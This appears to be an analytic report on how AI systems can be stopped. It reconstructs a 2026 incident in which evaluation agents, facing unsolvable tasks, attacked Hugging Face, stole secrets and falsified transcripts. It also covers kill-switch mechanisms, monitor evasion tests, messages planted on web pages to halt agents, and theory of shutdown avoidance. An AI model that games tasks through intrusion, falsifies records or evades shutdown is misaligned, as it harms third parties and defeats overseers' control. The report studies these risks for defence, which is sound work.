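| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
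| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. |

On 27 June, detection and verification both worked. The tool flagged the activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using an internal server to pass messages. On-call staff then advised against a stop, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The evaluation tested hacking skills, so staff may have taken the alert as a sign that it was working as intended.

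The responders' findings also did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. A week later, according to OpenAI, those leaders did not realise that the agents had a message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

The agents first took data from Hugging Face almost two weeks after the alert of 27 June, which left enough time for even a slow response. Deciding faster would have made no difference, because the staff had already decided to let the evaluation continue.

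### The restart on 7 July

The response on 5 July was more forceful but still partial. OpenAI took the compromised server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. It also closed the known flaw and reported it to the software's maker. The repair seemed to hold at first, as three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after discovering the compromise, and agents were on the internet again within about a day.

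OpenAI had repaired the server but had not dealt with the agents' reason for attacking it. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. These tasks were still in the evaluation when it resumed.

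The restart condition was therefore the most serious failure on the checklist. The advice of 27 June was also a mistake, and a clear trigger might have prevented it. But stopping that run would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which belonged to new experiments that OpenAI started on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI launched more sets on 10 and 11 July, while the agents were preparing and then carrying out the attack. These details come from an independent investigation by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A rule requiring someone to explain the agents' behaviour before the next launch would have given OpenAI several more chances to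 prevent the attack.

### How Hugging Face stopped an attacker it could not identify

Hugging Face had much less time than OpenAI. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines on a Saturday night, less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of its servers.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company doesn't give the hour, but on Thursday 16 July it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That probably means Monday 13 July, about two days after the first theft of data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed detection.

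The company closed the route the attacker had used, removed its access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It could do this without knowing whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran on. Identifying the source would have helped it get the agents switched off at OpenAI, but waiting for that would have given them another week.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack afterwards, it tried to use leading commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own computers instead. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

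Hugging Face ended what remained of the attack, but the limited length of the agents' runs also helped to stop it. In an independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Activity peaked on 11 July. By the next morning many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply. Hugging Face probably detected the attack after this decline had begun. The attack was still doing damage, though, because OpenAI's records show agents copying Hugging Face's private source code early on 13 July.

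Wijk and colleagues can't confirm the rest of the timeline. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July, and the company's investigation and planned repairs were outside their remit. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. We therefore have to rely on OpenAI for the accounts of 27 June and 5 July, which are fairly credible because they embarrass the company.

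Wijk and colleagues also found small-scale false entries in about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but responders who relied on the transcripts alone could have been misled about what the agents had done.

### OpenAI's response from 19 July

OpenAI had an early chance to connect the two events. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because an intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts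 (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI finally stopped the evaluation because of an attack on its own systems. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of them belonging to OpenAI's security tools. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. To protect the secrets, they would have had to detect, verify, decide, act and confirm within 160 minutes of the alert.

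Confirming the stop took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new launches of ExploitGym by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference of the main model. On 29 July, six days after staff had reported all the work shut down, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use.

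OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened. Alerts also help only if someone decides to act on them, and on 27 June nobody did.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Both cases involved leading AI companies and ended in a stop. To find out how often incidents end that way, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026, used 80 to develop a coding scheme and applied it to the other 1,400.

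Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded every incident. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed the coding scheme before they started. The procedure for resolving disagreements came after Perez had seen how the models disagreed on 200 incidents, but before Perez applied it to the whole set. Perez then decided the hard cases personally.

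Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of them, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off another 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

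The 80 per cent figure depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Yet Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, although it came after a car had killed a pedestrian.

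Perez also asked why nobody had stopped the 972 systems. In 340 cases, someone had the means and powers to do so but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology existed and nobody had the legal or institutional power to use it, or the technical means were missing.

| Incidents where something was missing | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
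| All | 506 | 126 |
| *By type of harm* | | |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| *By autonomy of the system* | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 5 | 30 |

Overall, missing authority was four times as common as missing technology. But much of this difference comes from deepfakes and other fabricated content, which Perez codes as a legal problem because there was no effective cross-border duty to remove it. Perez acknowledges that one could call many of these cases technical, since platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance.

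The pattern is reversed for physical harm and for agents, which are closer to what most people would call an AI emergency, but the numbers are small. Of the 30 agents that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents like OpenAI's. The vehicle cases are weak evidence about what it takes to stop a thousand agents on a company's servers. The physical harm cases that lacked a technical means of stopping include 18 chatbots and similar systems, mostly involving self-harm or bad medical advice.

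Agents were also stopped more often than other systems, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent. This could mean that people are quicker to intervene when a system acts by itself, or that such systems do more alarming things. Perez treats this result with caution because the models' answers matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

The database collects publicly known failures, so it may miss cases where a company quietly halts a system before it does any harm. The true share of dangerous systems that people stop could therefore be well above 20 per cent. Perez also measures how often people stopped a system but not how quickly, so we can't tell from the results how many of the 241 stops came in time.

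OpenAI's decision of 27 June came too late for Perez's data, but it would fit best among the 340 cases in which a stop was available and nobody used it. That category is one of the least certain, because the two models agreed in only about 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Their agreement scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

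## What can be switched off, and where does each kind of stop fail?

In July 2026, Hugging Face could shut the intruding agents out of its servers but could not switch them off, because they were running at OpenAI. An AI system needs a copy of its weights, credentials such as passwords and keys, a network connection, chips and electricity, and a different organisation may control each of these. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the possible interventions in six steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

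Their ladder doesn't include times. The last column below gives rough estimates, based partly on the incidents of 2026.

| Rung | Action | Who can take it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | Minutes if an alarm works, weeks if it doesn't |
| 2 | Revoke credentials or disconnect the network voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes, for credentials that someone knows about |
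| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Hours, or days to find every running version |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | Minutes to hours if the operator agrees, longer if a court has to order it |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the network | Network companies, internet exchanges and data centre operators | Unknown |
| 6 | Cut off the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Moments to open the circuit, but often a day or more before backup fuel runs out |

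### The easy case: a model that runs only on its developer's machines

Most people who use a commercial AI model have no copy of it and instead send requests to servers that the developer owns or rents. If no copies of the weights exist elsewhere, the developer can stop the model for everyone by refusing requests and ending the processes that run it. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users less than five hours after receiving the government's letter.

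The developer can also watch what the model does. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has had an AI monitor read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). On 27 June, staff let the agents continue after an alert, which the new rule would have allowed only if they had shown that the alert was false.

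Monitoring fails if a system hides its activity or nobody is watching carefully enough. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 others. Anthropic had designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't measure how much ordinary misbehaviour the monitoring would miss. METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

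On the second rung, responders leave the model running but take away what it needs to act. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks an agent's credentials. An operator can use it on one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for the credentials the product controls, but an agent may have others. According to Colgan and colleagues, agents have already acquired and used credentials that their operators didn't know about. Disconnecting the network keeps an agent from using any credentials on systems outside the disconnected part, but it also interrupts everyone else who shares the connection.

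Shutting down the model stops an agent whatever credentials it has, provided the developer knows everywhere the model is running. OpenAI began stopping its evaluation on 19 July, and ten days later it was still finding a version from the same model family in use. This was an easy case because OpenAI could search its own machines without anyone's permission.

The developer may also be unwilling to stop a system. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams and that they have explained away earlier warning signs. Anthropic resisted withdrawing Fable 5 for most of a day but complied within hours of a formal order, so reluctance may delay a stop without preventing it.

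### When someone else has a copy

Colgan and colleagues think people would most want to cut the electricity in a mid-level emergency, where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware but no developer can shut it down. They expect that in a civilisation-wide emergency, people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In one example, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building where companies rent space for their computers. The contract limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.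 It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The first three rungs fail here because the monitoring is unreliable, nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials, and the developer cannot reach the machines. The firm could still switch off its own agent, but it would first have to believe outsiders over its own records.

A capable system could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise stop it, so it would be a mistake to treat the failures as independent and multiply their probabilities. Colgan and colleagues therefore see simultaneous failure as something an adversarial system would try to arrange, rather than as bad luck.

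Copied weights create a similar problem, but without a contract or a known customer. The developer can shut down its own servers, but every copy elsewhere needs a separate stop. An open-weight model may have thousands of legitimate copies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody can recall or patch such a model after its release, and that people can remove or forge the information about where a copy came from. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, who points out that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down.

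The most capable models need far more computing power than a phone has, so a search for one of them can leave out most devices. But the search can't be limited to the giant sites where companies train models, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. More places could therefore run one, and they are smaller and harder to detect.

If an agent can copy itself, responders also have to stop copies faster than new ones start. Suppose each copy starts another every two hours, and responders take three hours to find and stop it. Each copy then leaves an average of one and a half successors, so the number keeps growing even though responders eventually stop each one. They would have to stop copies in less than two hours, or make it harder to start new ones. Cloud companies can make it harder by suspending the accounts that pay for the machines. Ansari rates this as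 already deployable, although customers can move to providers in another country, and suspensions don't affect computers that people own themselves. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

### Finding the building and cutting its connections

Using the last three rungs requires knowing where the hardware is. One way to locate a chip is to send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several places narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method would help find stolen chips, but it doesn't show which model a chip is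 running, so it wouldn't help in the case of the hacking firm, whose chips would be where everyone expected them.

Once responders know which building is involved, its operator can usually do more than the electricity company. The operator controls the backup generators and the supply to each customer's machines, and may be able to stop one customer without affecting the others. Relying on the operator fails if it refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems. A court could order an unwilling operator to act, but that would take time. Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route to a shutdown when private firms won't act voluntarily.

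Authorities could instead try to isolate the building from the internet. They would have to reach every company that connects it, and missing one could leave the agent online. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both. Even if disconnected, the agent would still be running and could affect anything it could access in the building.

### Why the computers keep running after a power cut

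Operators build data centres to survive the loss of the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they were cut off from the grid, and they call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". Grid records from northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, show that these backup systems can work well.

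On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds, and data centres using about 1,500 megawatts left the grid. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of them. Some of the data centres' controls count voltage disturbances and typically switch to backup after three within a minute. The data centre then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

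A much larger transfer took place on 22 July 2026. A line failed at 7:56 a.m., and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total at approximately 3,800 megawatts, the largest such transfer that the grid operator PJM has experienced. Power Magazine describes the switch as "a clean success" from inside the data centre. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

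These events are strong evidence that backup power can take over thousands of megawatts at very short notice. They don't show how long each site could keep running if someone deliberately cut its power, because nobody was trying to stop a computer in either case and the grid recovered quickly.

Fuel supplies are a better guide to how long a data centre can run without grid power. Batteries or flywheels power the computers while the diesel generators start, which takes around 30 seconds at Microsoft's data centres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Data Centers Use Diesel Generators?*. Sites typically store enough diesel for 24 to 96 hours. One site in Loudoun County, Virginia, has 245 generators that can produce 715 megawatts, about twice the power it expects to need from the grid.

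In the earlier example of a company with 60 minutes before irreversible harm, even the lower figure of 24 hours is far too long. Authorities could send people to switch off the generators, but anyone with that access could probably switch off the computers directly.

Some new data centres will hardly depend on the grid. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply and an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). In July, a smaller off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines, its main power supply, for 24 hours but kept running on backup diesel.

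Deliberately cutting power to many data centres at once would also disturb the grid. In July 2026, the US grid operator PJM had to reduce generation quickly because so much demand had disappeared.

### Chips that run only with a licence

A switch inside the chip would avoid the problem of backup power. But an ordinary remote switch needs to receive a signal, and someone who has stolen a chip can shield it or keep it offline. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. The design works as follows:

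1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block increases the chip's usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing some essential job, such as routing data, and the chip's calculations fail.

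The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is turned on, so the chip would need a new licence after even a brief loss of power. The batteries in a data centre would normally prevent such a loss.

Each chip would contain thousands of these blocks, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. According to Petrie, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must also resist attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

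The dead man's switch is slow because the chip continues until its allowance runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work. The allowance counts operations, not time, so a chip that has just received a day's allowance when the authoriser decides to stop it can run for another 24 hours at full speed, or 48 at half speed. Ten-minute licences would stop chips fast enough for many emergencies, but any break in communication longer than that would shut down every chip that depended on them. This makes the design better suited to stopping stolen chips than to stopping an agent that will do irreversible harm within the hour.

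Refusing a licence is also blunt, since it stops all the work on a chip. Petrie suggests that future versions could permit only particular models or tasks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler option, in which an unlicensed chip may keep running at reduced capacity. One version that Ansari discusses would cut performance to 1 per cent, which is almost as good as a stop when harm builds up gradually.

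Nobody has a working version of the embedded switch. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness and puts off-switches in the third, "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms like these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. People would continue to use older chips during those five and a half to eight years.

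A software version might arrive sooner. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie aimed for a system that companies could deploy within a year, ideally by updating the built-in software of chips they had already sold. Petrie later warned that this approach could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point.

### Attacks on the switch itself

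The embedded design moves much of the danger from the chip to the authoriser's secret keys. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and the switch would no longer stop anything. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips that relied on the keys would permanently stop working, which could itself cause an emergency.

Petrie's defences include keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can issue a licence. The last defence also affects who can order a stop. If every government in a group has to approve each licence, any one of them can halt the chips by refusing, whereas if a majority is enough, about half have to refuse. Requiring unanimity makes it easier both to stop a dangerous system and to abuse the power to do so.

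How secure the chips need to be depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid the rules to look for software flaws, while well-funded criminal groups might also tamper with the hardware. A government laboratory could rewire individual chips but couldn't realistically do this to thousands. It would do more damage by planting a flaw during design or manufacturing, because that could affect an entire production run. Ansari thinks protection doesn't need to be perfect if companies and criminals would find tampering more expensive than complying, and if tampering by a state would leave evidence that inspectors can find.

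Politics may be a greater obstacle. A few countries dominate the production of advanced chips, and Ansari expects many others to reject hardware that a foreign government could disable.

### Can outsiders halt an agent they do not run?

A victim of a harmful agent usually has no access to the agent's model, credentials or chips, but may control something the agent reads. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether a website could halt a visiting agent by putting a message on one of its pages. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful requests for tasks such as harassing people, collecting personal data and looking for security flaws in websites. It also has 250 harmless tasks to check whether the messages stop legitimate agents.

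The tests covered four kinds of agent: an ordinary one, one that could also process images, one whose operator had told it to ignore stop messages, and one based on a model without its usual safety training. The stop message was always on the second page the agent opened. The main score is the share of agents that halted as soon as they encountered the message, excluding those that had already refused the task.

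The four types of message were a direct command, a legal warning, a string of characters that a program had optimised to make a model refuse, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard came from an automated search for text that would lead the agent to conclude that its task was illegitimate.

| Message | Harmful agents halted (average) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Direct command | 46% | 1% |
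| Legal warning | 23% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 4% | 48% |
| AutoGuard | 47% | 22% |

Halt rates varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard halted 98 per cent of image-processing agents based on the model Grok-4.3. Across all the messages, agents based on GPT-5.2 halted in 46 per cent of cases and those based on Gemma4 in 9 per cent. AutoGuard halted 16 per cent of agents whose operator had told them to ignore such messages, so the method is weakest against an operator who expects it.

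AutoGuard also stops many harmless agents. Suppose 10,000 agents based on GPT-5.2 visit a website and 100 of them are harmful. AutoGuard halts about half of the harmful agents, so it would stop about 50. It would also prevent about 5,600 of the 9,900 harmless agents from finishing their tasks, or more than 110 for each harmful agent it halted. Lee and colleagues suggest using the messages only on sensitive pages, such as payment and account settings pages. That would limit the damage, but on those pages the messages could still stop a customer's agent as well as a thief's.

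Even these results are optimistic, because the agents in the test always received the message. A real agent might never open the page, or might leave out the message when processing it. Lee and colleagues ran each condition only once and tested only agents that browse the web. They also measured whether an agent halted, not whether halting prevented harm in the real world. A website could use the message to gain some time but couldn't rely on it as a kill switch, because the agent's operator could start the agent again.

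### Is a kill switch impossible?

The Indian Express (2026) reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, although it doesn't cite a survey. Among its reasons are that AI systems run in many data centres with backup systems, hackers might take over the switch, agents might resist it, and redesigning chips could take years. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, as calling a universal switch "near impossible" and reports that he compares it to shutting down the internet globally.

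These are good reasons to doubt that one switch could stop every AI system, but much weaker reasons to doubt that anyone can stop a particular one. Rebholz advises organisations to control the agents they run and keep other people's agents out. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing every agent, giving each its own identity and revoking its access when necessary. Organisations can already do this with tools that cloud platforms provide.

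Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually stopped their models in the summer of 2026, so the broad claim that a kill switch is impossible is wrong. But these were closed models, and neither case is known to have involved a copy outside the developer's control, so we can learn little from them about how well people could stop a stolen model or an agent trying to keep itself running.

How hard a system is to stop depends partly on decisions people make before deploying it. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the developer had signed a contract that gave it no way to shut down the hacking firm's agent. The developer could have insisted on knowing where the model would run and on having a tested way to stop it there. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, because it doesn't know who will download them.

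## Will an AI system let itself be stopped?

A developer can end a model's processes without the model's cooperation. But many everyday stops are instructions that work only if the AI agent obeys them, and even a forced stop may fail if the agent has worked against it beforehand. Since at least 2008, theorists have studied whether a capable system would do that, and researchers have recently begun to test it.

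### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it is switched off. A system that books flights or looks for software flaws will also usually achieve less if someone switches it off, so staying on helps with almost any goal.

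The question matters only if the system can tell that people might shut it down and can influence whether they do. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that can do neither, so people can switch it off whatever its goal is. An agent that can browse the web and write to people has more options. Here, as in Thornley's paper, words like "want" and "know" are shorthand for how a system acts.

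Other reasons can also outweigh an agent's reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on could help with one goal and conflict with another, so we can't use the argument to predict what the agent will do unless we know how much weight it gives each goal.

### Corrigibility

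In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. A corrigible system must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

They tried to design a simple agent with these properties. The agent maximises a score, and the obvious approach is to give it one score for doing its work and another for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose it expects 10 points from its work. If shutting down earns 5, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. Only a shutdown score of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that number has to change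 whenever the agent expects more or fewer points from its work.

A method called utility indifference keeps adjusting the shutdown score to match what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent does shut down when someone presses the button, but they found two serious faults:

- The agent has no reason to make the systems it builds obey the button. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even a tiny cost to make the machines stop when it does. In a company's network, the equivalent would be the jobs and other agents it has started.
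- The agent may arrange for someone or something to press the button after bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent then expects 10, because its score for shutdown matches what it would get with the button unpressed.

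No design they examined met all their requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the system's goal. The paper argues that a system that escaped human control would then switch itself off instead of harming people. It acknowledges that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

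A system that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid interruptions. If people keep interrupting it just before it earns a reward, it may learn to disable its stop button. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that whether this happens depends on how the system learns, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

Q-learning, a common method, is already safe in their sense. It values each action by assuming that the best available actions will follow, so an interruption doesn't make the action before it look worse. Sarsa, another method, uses the actions that actually followed, including those an interruption forced on the system. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safe too.

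The result requires some limits on how often people interrupt the system. It also covers only what a system learns from being interrupted. A system could learn its task perfectly, unaffected by interruptions, and still find that disabling the stop button helps with the task.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would benefit from leaving its off switch alone. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

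Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a human who errs 30 per cent of the time | 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 | 5.7 |
| Switch itself off | – | 0 |

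A faultless human blocks only the harmful action, so the robot gains 2 points by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the human has an error rate of *e*, deferring is worth 9 − 11*e* points, which falls below the 7 points for bypassing the human once the error rate exceeds about 18 per cent. If the human errs 30 per cent of the time, for example, the robot does better by bypassing them.

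This is a problem for emergency oversight because people who decide in a hurry are likely to make more mistakes. An overseer who errs 5 per cent of the time after an hour's thought might err 30 per cent of the time when given one minute. The same robot would defer to the overseer's decision after an hour's thought but bypass one made in a minute.

The kind of mistake also matters. Of the 3.3 points lost to the error-prone human, 2.7 come from blocking good actions and only 0.6 from allowing bad ones. If the overseer missed every bad action but never blocked a good one, the robot would still get 7 points, the same as if it acted at once. But it would have a reason to bypass an overseer who blocked more than about 22 per cent of good actions, even one who caught every bad action. In this example, needless stops make the robot better off without its overseer, and a hurried person who stops anything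 doubtful will make many of them.

A pause loses less value than a cancellation. If a good action that the human wrongly stopped could still go ahead later and be worth 8, deferring to the human who errs 30 per cent of the time would be worth 7.86, so the robot would again do better to defer.

In this game, the robot can be right to bypass the human, because the points measure what is good for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. The danger is overconfidence. If the true chance of harm is 0.3 but the robot estimates it at 0.1, the robot acts at once and the human gets an average of 1 point. Deferring would have given an average of 3.1, even with the same error-prone human.

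Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that designers make machines appropriately uncertain about what people want. But a machine that is too uncertain is less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their guarantee also depends on the human's decision being the machine's only source of information about what is good. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

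Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make a system let itself be stopped. They imagine a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The original game also assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which may be too optimistic for an emergency. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error.

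### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents than those that maximise a score. In the first, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. If it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that tampering costs nothing and that the agent meets six conditions:

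- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are consistent, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

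This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom be so neutral. Its conditions are the first two from the previous theorem plus *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. For example, if an agent prefers finding more facts to finding fewer, and can find between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. The agent can be neutral about at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it will prefer one run to the other.

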